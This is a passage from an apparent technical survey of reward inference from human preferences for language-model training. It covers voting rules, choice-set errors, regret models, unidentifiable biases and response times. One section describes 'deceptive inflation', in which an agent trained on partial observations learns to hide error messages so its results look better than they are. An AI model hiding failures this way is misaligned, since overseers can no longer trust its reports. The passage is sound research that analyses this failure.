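Failing to identify the average reward matters less if the chosen option is still nearly the best. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss as the highest achievable average reward divided by the average reward of the option a method chooses. They assume every reward lies between 0 and 1, everyone has the same β, and an unlimited number of people each make a few choices.

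For a bad case, suppose β = 10 and 4.8% of people value A at 1 and every other option at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other option at 0.01. Every comparison then splits evenly, so single choices from anonymous people do not show which option is A. A's average reward is 0.048, and every other option's is 0.0095. With many options, any method will almost certainly choose another option and get a fifth of A's average reward.

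| β | Worst-case ratio for any method, at least | Worst-case ratio for Borda, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

The first bound is (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)) when there are many options and each person makes one choice, and the second bound is its square. The maximal lotteries voting rule achieves the first bound exactly. It picks an option at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other option would beat the pick more than half the time on average.

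Borda does worse when developers must also keep a language model close to its pretrained version. Gölz and colleagues show that the worst-case ratio for standard reward learning can then grow exponentially with β. If most comparisons involve an option the model can rarely produce, the fitted reward may be inaccurate for the options the model can produce. Nash learning from human feedback, which applies maximal lotteries under the same constraint, keeps the first bound.

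### Averages need a common scale

All these results about average reward assume that one unit of reward means the same for everyone. We cannot recover this common scale from choices, because they identify only β times each person's reward. If we set β = 1 for everyone, we measure each person's reward in units of their own noise.

If the minority in the opening example actually had β = 4 and a gap of −1, they would make the same choices as before, but the average gap would be 0.65 × 1.5 − 0.35 × 1 = 0.625, so A would be better on average. Asking each person a million times would not distinguish this case from the original one. Rescaling everyone's preferences so that their best and worst options are 1 apart would make the average gap 0.30, but with two options this rescaling is equivalent to majority voting.

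The zero point is less of a problem. Adding a constant to all of one person's rewards raises every option's average equally. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that an analyst can therefore centre each person's rewards at zero without affecting the ranking. But the zero point affects the ratios that Gölz and colleagues bound. Adding 1 to every reward in their bad case would leave the choices the same but lower the ratio from 5 to 1.04.

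The need for a common scale is an old problem in social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences into a collective decision. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting procedure based only on rankings satisfies a short list of basic requirements. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1977 result by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers that rewards can be averaged once they are comparable between people. The paper's method recovers the average from response times, but it assumes that everyone has the same decision threshold, which amounts to a common β.

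### Voting rules as the target

An analyst who doubts that rewards are comparable across people may prefer a voting rule, such as the Borda count, to an average of rewards. If people choose without noise, a person's contribution to an option's Borda score is the share of the other options that they rank below it. Multiplying all their rewards by ten doesn't change that share, so the score doesn't require putting different people's rewards on a common scale. The pooled choice probabilities determine the Borda score, so an analyst can estimate it consistently from anonymous data.

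Borda count ignores how strong people's preferences are, which may even be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues criticise it for overlooking the strong needs of low-income students, but they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Shirali and colleagues defend the average by arguing that adding a constant to one person's rewards should not change the collective ranking. This rules out maximising the reward of the worst-off person, for example, because adding 10 to all of one person's rewards could change who is worst off. Among rules that score each option only by people's rewards for that option, the requirement leaves only weighted averages, under some technical conditions. The argument doesn't apply to Borda because Borda also uses people's rewards for the other options. Shirali and colleagues regard the choice of rule as a social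 and policy question, and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

Different voting rules can also produce different winners. Suppose three annotators prefer A to B and B to C, while two prefer B to C and C to A, and all of them choose without noise. B has the highest Borda score because it wins seven comparisons to A's six. But A beats each of the others by three votes to two, so maximal lotteries choose A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses several rules of this kind as alternative targets for training language models.

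The same example shows that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda. If the three who like A best claim to like B least, B's wins fall from seven to four, C's rise to five, and A comes first with six.

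## What happens when people judge by other options or evidence than the model assumes?

Even if a person follows the softmax rule exactly, an analyst can infer the wrong reward when wrong about which options the person considered, what they saw or what they were judging.

### Options the person never considered

Suppose a shop stocks A, B and C, but A is on a high shelf where the person never sees it. With β = 1, they choose B 73% of the time, C 27% of the time and A never. An analyst who assumes they chose from all three concludes that A is the worst, and the maximum likelihood estimate of A's reward goes towards minus infinity.

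The ranking can also be wrong even if the person sees A some of the time. If they see it half the time, they choose A 33% of the time, B 49% and C 18%. The estimated gap between B and C is still correct, but A is estimated to be 0.38 worse than B when it is really 1 better. The estimated ranking puts B above A whenever the person sees A less than about 63% of the time.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies this problem for demonstrations, where the analyst has to guess which alternatives the person considered. In the simulations, a simulated person shows a robot one route through a grid that contains lava, choosing the best route in their own set of options. The robot is given the reward for reaching the goal, which is 2, but must infer the rewards for touching lava and for each extra step. It infers them once using the person's real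 set of options and once using a wrong set. The table gives the average true reward that the robot loses by using the wrong set, over 24 cases of each kind.

| Robot's list of options | Did the person consider the best option? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

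The median loss was zero for every kind of error, because the robot often chose an equally good route despite its mistake. The first two averages are equal in size and opposite in sign because, when the best option is in both sets, the person picks it either way. If the robot loses 0.3 by assuming set X when the true set is Y, it gains 0.3 by assuming Y when the true set is X. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is zero if both cases are equally likely.

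The last kind of error produced a loss of 24.7 in one case. Losses can be this large because the person's choice may be the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose option C is worse than A and B, but a person considers only C and D, which is worse still, and picks C. An analyst who assumes the person chose from A, B and C takes this as evidence that C is better than A and B. If D were also on the analyst's list, the choice would at least count as evidence that C is better than D. In one simulation, the person chose between two long routes through lava and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's other options were all shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked long routes and lava.

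Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards too long a list, which makes such reversals less likely. Long lists still cause errors when the person overlooks the best option, as in the shop. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal and so missed one that avoided the lava. The robot lost 0.666 by assuming that they had rejected it. These figures come from small grids, mostly with randomly chosen option sets, so they don't show how large the losses would be in practice. An error in the list is easy to detect when the person picks something that isn't on it.

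### Judging only what is visible

In a comparison, the analyst knows which two options the person saw, but the person may not know everything about them. Lang and colleagues model a person who sees only part of what an AI system does. After an observation o, the person assigns a probability B(τ | o) to each trajectory τ that could have produced it. They judge the observation by its expected return,

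G_B(o) = Σ B(τ | o) G(τ),

and the log odds of choosing o over o′ are β(G_B(o) − G_B(o′)). An analyst who assumes that the person saw everything learns an apparent return for each trajectory, which is how good it looked to the person. Training an AI system on this reward teaches it to look good.

For example, suppose an agent can try to install a program, and the attempt succeeds half the time. A success is worth 4, doing nothing is worth 0, and a failure with an error message is worth −1. If the agent hides the error message, a failure is worth −2, because the problem is then harder to fix. Trying with errors visible is therefore worth 1.5 on average, and trying with errors hidden is worth 1.

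A hidden failure and doing nothing both leave an empty log. If the person thinks an empty log has a 10% chance of being a hidden failure, they value it at −0.2. Hiding errors then appears to be worth (4 − 0.2)/2 = 1.9, so the agent learns to hide them. Trying openly would look better only if the person thought that more than half of empty logs were hidden failures.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation because the learned policy has a higher apparent return than the best policy and makes the person overestimate its results by a larger amount.

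The other failure is overjustification, where the agent learns a policy whose results the person underestimates less but whose true return is lower. Suppose an installation that always succeeds is worth 2 to the person, and having to read a detailed log reduces that value by 0.5. If an empty log leaves them only 40% confident that the agent installed anything, an installation without a log appears to be worth 0.8 and one with a log 1.5. The agent learns to write the log, although the person would be better off without it. If the person were more than 75% confident, the empty log would look better, but the agent could then produce an empty log by doing nothing.

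When what the person sees is a fixed function of what happens and judging by appearances leads to a worse policy, at least one of these failures must occur. A policy's apparent return minus its true return equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. The learned policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so this difference is larger for the learned policy. Its average overestimate must therefore be larger, its average underestimate smaller, or both.

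### When knowing the person's beliefs helps

An analyst who knows what the person believed can link each judgement to what the person thought had happened. Suppose the person's choices show that they value an empty log 0.8 more than a report that the agent did nothing. If they think an empty log has a 40% chance of meaning a successful installation and a 60% chance of meaning the agent did nothing, they must value a success 0.8/0.4 = 2 more than the agent doing nothing.

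In other cases, an analyst who knows the person's beliefs still can't identify the reward. In the example with hidden errors, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. Suppose the person thinks there is a 10% chance that it was. Adding 9 to the return of successes where the agent was set to hide errors and subtracting 1 from the return of other successes changes none of the person's choices, because the expected change is 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. With these new returns, hiding errors is worth 5.5 and trying openly is worth 1. An analyst with a perfect model of the person's beliefs could therefore still train the agent to hide errors.

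Lang and colleagues prove that when the person's beliefs are known, their comparisons determine the return except for an added constant and any added change that meets two conditions. The change must be the return of some reward function on states, and it must average to zero under the person's beliefs after every possible observation. If only the zero change meets both conditions, the person's choices determine the optimal policy.

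They tested this approach on two simulated installation tasks, in four settings where standard learning failed. Accounting for the person's beliefs produced the best policy in three of the settings. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the return was still ambiguous in that setting.

The analyst must also get the person's beliefs roughly right. In the first example, assuming a 50% chance of success instead of 40% would give an estimate of 1.6 instead of 2. Lang and colleagues prove that if the correct beliefs would identify the return, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the estimate. But people don't form probabilities over every possible sequence of events, and nobody could write them all down.

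*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore models beliefs about a smaller set of features. Suppose a person watches videos of a robot hand and cares about whether it grasps a ball and whether it scratches the table. They rate one video at 4, believing the hand grasped the ball and left the table unscratched. They rate another at −1, believing the hand scratched the table and had a 50% chance of having grasped the ball. A scratch without a grasp must then be worth −1 − 4/2 = −3. In general, the analyst can infer a trajectory's return if its true features are a weighted sum of the features the person believed they saw in the observations.

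The main theory assumes that people can report values directly instead of only making choices. The analyst's features don't have to match the person's exactly, as long as they can express every reward and judgement that the person's features could. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to find such features, but have not tested this.

### Judging decisions instead of results

Even people who see everything may not judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. One clip might show a car speeding towards a wall, and another a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the second contains a penalty so far, but most people would probably prefer it.

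Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)],

where the sum runs over the steps of the clip. V*(s) is the return from acting optimally from state s onwards, and Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a first and then acting optimally. The log odds of choosing one clip over another are β times the second clip's regret minus the first's. Suppose every step costs 1 until a vehicle reaches its goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2, but their regrets are 0 and 4.

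If people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons of all clips of a given length identify the set of optimal policies, which is a weaker result than identifying the reward itself. A clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so the clips people like best show which actions are optimal in each state. The result holds with or without noise, and even if γ is unknown.

Knox and colleagues show that comparisons based on summed reward can fail to identify the optimal policies in three situations.

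The first case is when choices are noiseless. Suppose a safe action pays 0, and a risky one is equally likely to win 11 or lose 10. A person who judges by summed reward prefers winning to the safe result and the safe result to losing. They would make the same choices if the win were only 9, even though the safe action would then be better on average, so their choices don't show which action is better. A person who judges by regret would prefer the risky action when the possible win is 11, even if it loses, and the safe action when the possible win is 9.

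The second case is when episodes vary in length but people compare only clips of equal length. Adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change their choices, but it can change a reward of -1 per step to +1, so that the best policy is to never reach the goal.

The third is when each clip has only one step. Future rewards then don't affect the comparison, so people's choices contain no information about γ.

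To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught subjects to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination, lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and paid small costs along the way. After excluding subjects who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

The average negative log-likelihood of held-out choices was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. These values correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the choice the person made. Regret predicted choices better than summed reward, but neither model predicted them very well. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people were also more likely to choose the clip that improved the van's position more.

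The regret model also needed less data. With about 90 preferences or fewer, it produced a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model, and with 181 or more, both always produced one. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons to help the summed-reward model, and without them it did worse than random driving. But the regret model makes the demanding assumption that people can recognise the best decisions.

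### Mistaking regret for reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, study the case where people judge by regret but the analyst assumes they judge by summed reward. The analyst then learns the optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), and treats it as the reward. The advantage is zero for the best action in each state and negative for the others, so maximising it gives the same optimal policies as the true reward. This may help explain why standard methods often work well even when their model of people is wrong.

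Small errors in the estimate can undo this. Suppose two moves take a vehicle around in a circle. Both have a true advantage of zero, but the estimated reward for each is 0.1 too high. Circling 100 times then appears to earn 20, so the vehicle may never go to its destination. Even an estimate without errors can lead to the wrong action if the transitions change, because the advantage is a potential-shaped version of the reward.

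An analyst can also try to influence which criterion people judge by. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues asked some subjects "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had nine people. The first question made choices fit summed reward slightly but significantly better than a neutral question did. The second did not significantly change how well choices fit regret.

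Training people to calculate summed reward or regret had a clearer effect on their choices in the same task. When subjects moved to a new task, training in summed reward still affected their choices, but training in regret did not. Untrained subjects' choices already fit regret better than summed reward, and the calculation may have tired the trained subjects.

Making people follow the assumed model doesn't always improve the learned reward. On the original task, training people to judge by summed reward made their choices fit that model better, but the rewards learned from those choices produced worse policies than the rewards learned from untrained people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the summed-reward model's identifiability problems.

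### Is there a stable reward to estimate?

The softmax rule allows a person's choices to vary but assumes that the reward behind them stays the same. Suppose that, with β = 1, a person's reward for A is 2 higher than their reward for B under one wording of the question and 1 lower under another. The estimated gap converges to 1.1 in A's favour if 80% of the questions use the first wording, and to 0.4 in B's favour if 20% do. With enough data either estimate is precise, but its value depends on how often the analyst used each wording.

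Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the judgements used to train language models reflect no stable preference. They examined pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person within each of two datasets: PRISM, in which people score chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

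Some of these differences may be reasonable, because similar prompts can get different answers or deserve different ratings. Among 683 pairs of near-duplicate prompts and answers in PRISM, 20% were inconsistent. But some cases are hard to explain as preferences. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

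Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency affects group judgements in PluriHarms. They measured how much each person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided this by the variation among randomly chosen prompts the person had rated. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. They also simulated panels of five annotators who decided by majority whether a prompt was harmful, using 50 as the threshold. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority's decision for 18.6% of prompts.

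This shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that filtering them improves the decisions. The measure doesn't compare repeated ratings of the same prompt, so it can give a low consistency score to someone who correctly distinguishes mild from severe prompts on one theme. Changing the pool can also flip close decisions, whichever annotators remain. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels drawn from only the more consistent half reached different decisions on 17 prompts, and panels drawn from only the less consistent half did so on 11.

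Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model and how common the problem is in other datasets. People may judge more consistently when they compare two concrete answers than when they rate harm on a scale. A more detailed noise model might also handle some of the inconsistency. For example, if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, an analyst can treat this as a weak preference for A. Inattention could explain some cases, although Ghafouri and colleagues report inconsistency even among people who passed attention checks.

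They recommend asking each annotator to judge 5–8% of items twice, which would raise the cost by about the same percentage. This would identify people who answer almost at random, but it could not distinguish someone with no preference from someone whose preference depends on the context.

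## Can systematic errors be told apart from goals?

Softmax choice probabilities depend only on β times the reward, so reversing the signs of both leaves them unchanged. Choices therefore can't show that people tend to choose what they want, and an analyst who takes β to be positive is assuming that they do.

This assumption can be hard to spot. Liu and colleagues allow β to be zero or negative for some annotators, but they fix part of the formula for β at a known value, which determines the sign of β as well as its scale. If that part is 1, an annotator whose other features are all zero has β = 1, so the analyst has assumed that this annotator prefers better answers.

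Few people would dispute that β is usually positive, but the same question arises with any systematic mistake. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Most people would blame the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A model that allows only random errors can't tell whether the student underestimated the time and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later. An analyst who attributed the delay to impatience might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

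### Any behaviour fits any reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) states the problem in general terms. It defines a planner as a function that takes a reward and returns behaviour. Softmax with β = 1 is one planner and softmax with β = −1 is another. Others build in short-sightedness or misjudged probabilities. The analyst has to infer both the planner and the reward from behaviour alone.

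Even if the analyst knows what the person would do in every situation, any reward can produce that behaviour with some planner. One such planner returns the same behaviour whatever the reward is. For example, if a person always chooses A, their rewards for A, B and C could be 2, 1 and 0, or they could be 0, 1 and 2 with a planner that always picks A.

This resembles the result for unrestricted noise in games, where any choices fit any rewards. The ambiguity is worse than with potential shaping, which an analyst can often rule out by watching the person in a second environment, because here some planner also fits the behaviour in the second environment.

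An assistant that knows nothing about the reward can't guarantee low regret either, where regret is the amount by which its policy falls short of the best one. If the reward is r, the regret is the distance between the policy's total and the best possible total. If the reward is −r, it is the distance between the policy's total under r and the worst possible total under r. These distances add up to the whole range from best to worst, so at least one is half the range or more. For example, always supplying B has a regret of 1 whether the rewards are 2, 1 and 0 or −2, −1 and 0, while always supplying A has a regret of 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that gives this bound for every policy.

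### Simple explanations that are wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, does not lead to the right planner and reward. They measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

If a planner and reward fit the behaviour, we can turn a program for the pair into a program for the behaviour by adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward. The behaviour is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest such pair. Adding a few more instructions to a program for the behaviour gives any of the first three pairs in the table below, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, so these pairs are also close to the simplest.

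The last column shows what happens if an assistant maximises the reward in each pair. The person's true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, but the person always chooses B by mistake.

| Planner | Reward | Assistant's choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and returns the observed behaviour | 0 for everything | Any option | 0 to 2 |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what the person does, 0 otherwise | B | 1 |
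| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what the person does, 0 otherwise | A or C | 0 or 2 |
| Reverses the reward's sign, then plans as the person really does | The true reward with its sign reversed | C | 2 |

Under the first two pairs, the person never makes a mistake, while under the third, they do the worst possible thing at every step. The fourth pair keeps all the person's real biases and generalises the ambiguity in the sign of β. It differs from the true pair by only two minus signs, so the two are about equally complex.

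The argument depends on using a programming language in which these steps are short. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is a single symbol, but they would already need to know which pair is true. Other measures of simplicity do not help much. Penalising only complex rewards favours the first pair, and penalising only complex planners favours the second and third. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting a program's running time does not solve the problem.

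### A gap in the simplicity argument

A pair can be close to the simplest and still be very unlikely. In a common formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's prior probability. If the true pair were 20 bits shorter than a degenerate one, it would be about a million times as probable. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the true pair to be considerably more complex than the simplest one. They conjecture that it is, and give several reasons.

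One reason is that the true pair must describe every bias in detail. In experiments on anchoring, for instance, an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their minds about it, so choosing one account of a person's biases seems to require information that isn't in their behaviour. Despite long efforts, nobody has found a simple way to infer goals from behaviour.

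For these reasons the true pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. If that behaviour comes from desires and imperfect planning, the shortest program for it may describe both. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that whole description plus a few extra instructions, and a preference for simplicity would favour the true pair. But the brain may not divide neatly into a planner and a reward, and the shortest program for behaviour may contain neither.

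The fourth pair is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on the conjecture. The programming language determines whether this pair is slightly longer or shorter than the true pair, and the language has nothing to do with what the person wants.

An analyst can still predict behaviour, since all the pairs make the same predictions. The problem arises when someone wants to help the person do better than they would on their own.

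The theorem also covers only evidence from behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confident play, that he will. She calls in both cases, but someone who could inspect her reasoning might see whether she used the cards or Bob's behaviour. They would still need to know what each part of her reasoning represented.

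### Assumptions that separate errors from goals

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) makes the same point about algorithms, which can infer a reward from behaviour only by assuming how rewards lead to behaviour.

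One approach is to start with tasks where the reward seems obvious. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a server who earns a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise. If the analyst also restricts the form of the server's beliefs, the server's choices reveal what they think each action will lead to. The analyst is still assuming that the server wants to win rather than to impress the crowd or finish early.

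An analyst who uses a person's biases in one task to infer their goals in another must assume that the biases carry over. Shah and colleagues consider this reasonable for variations of one task, but note that people may use different rules of thumb in different kinds of task. Even if the planner is the same in every task, the analyst can't distinguish someone who maximises r from someone who minimises −r. Knowing the rewards in some tasks would settle this, as would assuming that the person is close to optimal.

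### Learning biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested both of these assumptions on simulated people moving through 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. The simulated people were either optimal or had one of five biases: overconfidence, underconfidence, short-sightedness, and naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounting. The researchers simulated each type with and without softmax noise.

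The planner was a neural network designed to imitate step-by-step planning. In one method, the network first learned to reproduce behaviour in 7,000 grids with known rewards. The researchers then held the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained behaviour in another 1,000 grids. The second method did not require knowing any of the simulated people's rewards. The researchers trained the network to imitate optimal planning, then adjusted the network and the estimated rewards together to fit 8,000 examples of behaviour.

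The table gives averages over the 12 types of simulated person. The first column of figures shows the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner obtains by pursuing the inferred reward. The second shows how often the fitted model predicted the person's actions after the walls of the grid had moved.

| Method | Share of possible reward | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal behaviour | 67% | 59% |
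| Assume softmax behaviour | 80% | 59% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 90% | 60% |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 86% | 61% |
| Learn both, without that start | 3% | 69% |

The last method predicted behaviour best but learned almost nothing useful about the reward. We would expect this from the impossibility result, since a model can fit the behaviour well with the wrong reward.

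Shah and colleagues were nevertheless cautious about learning biases, because a neural network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planner recovered 98% of the possible reward, compared with 86–89% for the learned planners. The researchers concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. The full results are more mixed, because the exact planner did very well for every noiseless type of simulated person except the short-sighted one, but recovered only 9% for an otherwise optimal person with softmax noise, and 72% on average.

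### When a known bias reveals more than optimal choice

A bias can even make goals easier to infer. For example, an analyst might know that B's reward is 1 and that A's is either 2 or 0.5. As in the earlier example, B leaves the person rested the next day, which is worth an extra 1.8, and A leaves them tired. A rational person chooses B in both cases, so the analyst learns nothing about A's reward from the choice. A person who ignores the next day chooses A if its reward is 2 and B if its reward is 0.5, so the analyst can infer A's reward from the choice.

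But this works only if the analyst knows about the bias. An analyst who assumed that the person planned ahead, and who set no prior limits on A's reward, would infer from a choice of A that its reward was above 2.8.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) studied this effect in simulations with eight types of deviation from rationality, including optimism, an exaggerated sense of control, and softmax noise. The simulations used small random decision problems with 64 possible rewards, and the analyst was told exactly which bias the person had. For every type except a distorted perception of gains and losses, at least one level of severity made 30 steps of behaviour more informative than 30 steps of rational behaviour. Many other levels made it less informative.

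They found the same thing in a simulation of a driver merging into a lane between two other cars. The analyst had to infer which of four weights the driver put on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same way whatever the weight, so the analyst learned almost nothing about it. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged normally if the weight was low, but went off the road to overtake if it was high enough. Observing this driver left the analyst, on average, about as uncertain as if two equally likely weights remained.

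When the analyst wrongly assumed softmax with β = 10, the resulting estimates could be worse than the initial beliefs. An analyst who knew the type of bias but not its severity often did much better. Assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness also beat assuming softmax.

Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because checking the answers in an experiment with real people would require knowing those people's true rewards, and finding those rewards would require assumptions about the same biases. The simulation results therefore show how valuable it would be to know a person's biases, but not how to identify them.

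### Errors that repeat

Softmax also treats a person's errors as independent. Suppose someone has three routes to work, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Even if they take B four days in a row, softmax with β = 1 gives B a 24% chance on the fifth day. Most people would expect B again, because commuters have habits.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) models such habits by applying softmax to whole policies instead of separate actions. A person follows a policy π with probability proportional to exp(β J(π)), where J(π) is the policy's expected return. Each observed action then changes the probabilities of the policies the person might be following.

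For example, suppose there are three possible policies, each of which takes its usual route on 90% of days and each of the other two routes on 5%. If J is the average daily reward and β = 1, the person has a 28% chance of taking route B on the first day. After four days of B, the chance of taking it again the next day rises to 90%.

Habits greatly reduce what repeated choices reveal about an unknown reward. Suppose the reward for taking route A is either 1 higher or 1 lower than for route B, and the person takes B every day. If the person chooses independently each day by the softmax rule, four days give odds of 55 to 1 that B is better, starting from even odds. If the person chose once by that rule and has kept to the same route ever since, the odds are only 2.7 to 1, and more days would not change them. To learn more, the analyst needs to see other choices, or other people with the same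 reward.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. They assumed that the players' reward was known. In all three kitchens, ordinary softmax predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. Their model did nearly as well as one trained on many recordings of other players, although its only data on each person came from one game of less than three minutes.

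Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference but did not test this. They argue that if softmax can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't lead to the correct reward when the reward is unknown. This claim is too strong if we only need to rank the options, because a wrong noise model can still rank them correctly when people compare every pair equally often. Their own model also assumes that people are close to optimal. Someone who chooses option B every day may have a bad habit or may simply like B, and an analyst can't tell which without already knowing the reward.

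### People who are still learning what they like

A new user of a film service might watch several genres before learning that they prefer thrillers. Their early choices are poor evidence of what they like, even if they make no mistakes given what they know. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from such choices without seeing how much the person enjoyed each film.

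They first assume only that the person learns well, meaning that the person's average regret per choice shrinks to zero. The observer can then find a good option by copying the person's latest choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret is at most 1 more than the person's. But the observer can't learn how good the other options are. A person who always chooses A has no regret whether the rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0 or all equal.

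The observer can learn more if the person applies the softmax rule to their current estimates of the rewards and those estimates converge to the true values. Early choices make up a shrinking share of the record, so the observer can ignore the learning and take the logarithms of the overall choice frequencies. Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than B's and β = 1, but for the first 100 choices the person thinks the rewards are equal, and after that they know the true gap. The expected frequencies imply a gap of 0.89 after 1,000 choices and 0.99 after 10,000.

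Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove bounds on this method's error, with one part from chance variation in the choices and another from the person's early misjudgements. Both parts are larger if the person rarely chooses some of the options. In problems where choices affect later ones, the method recovers only the differences in value between actions, so it identifies the reward only up to potential shaping.

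These bounds require the person to learn the truth eventually, and some biases prevent this. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that a person who gives too little weight to bad news and holds on to their prior expectations may keep choosing a worse option forever, even with a learning strategy that normally works well. An observer who assumed that the person had finished learning would conclude that they preferred that option. The observer can't identify this bias through passive observation, but the paper proves that they can by intervening with a block of trials in which the reward is zero.

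## Can response times and other measurements supply what choices leave out?

An annotator who picks A within two seconds probably has a stronger preference than one who picks it after a minute, but a record of only their choices doesn't show this difference. Analysts can resolve some ambiguities by recording how long people take or by asking them a different kind of question.

### The drift-diffusion model

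Psychologists often model choices and their timing together with the drift-diffusion model. As a person compares A with B, evidence W builds up from zero:

W(τ) = vτ + N(τ).

Here τ is time, the drift v is the reward difference r(A) − r(B), and N is random noise whose variance grows by 1 per unit of time. The person chooses A if W reaches a boundary h first, and B if it reaches −h first.

If we ignore time, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The average of exp(−2vW) stays at 1 while the evidence accumulates, so if the person ends up choosing A with probability p,

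p exp(−2vh) + (1 − p) exp(2vh) = 1.

The solution is p = σ(2hv), which is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2h. A cautious person who waits for more evidence has a higher β.

When the person stops, the evidence averages h(2p − 1). The noise averages zero, so this must equal the drift times the average time, which gives

average time = h(2p − 1)/v.

As v approaches zero, the average time approaches h². The table uses h = 0.5, so β = 1. Its last two columns show the standard error of the estimated gap after 1,000 comparisons of one pair, assuming the analyst knows h.

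| Reward gap | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time | Error from choices | Error from choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.231 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.190 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.083 | 0.64 | 0.11 |

Response times help most when the preference is strong. When the reward gap between two options is 6, choices reveal little about its size, but the person answers three times as fast as when the options are equally good. When the gap is zero, response times add no precision to the estimate.

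### Estimating one shared reward

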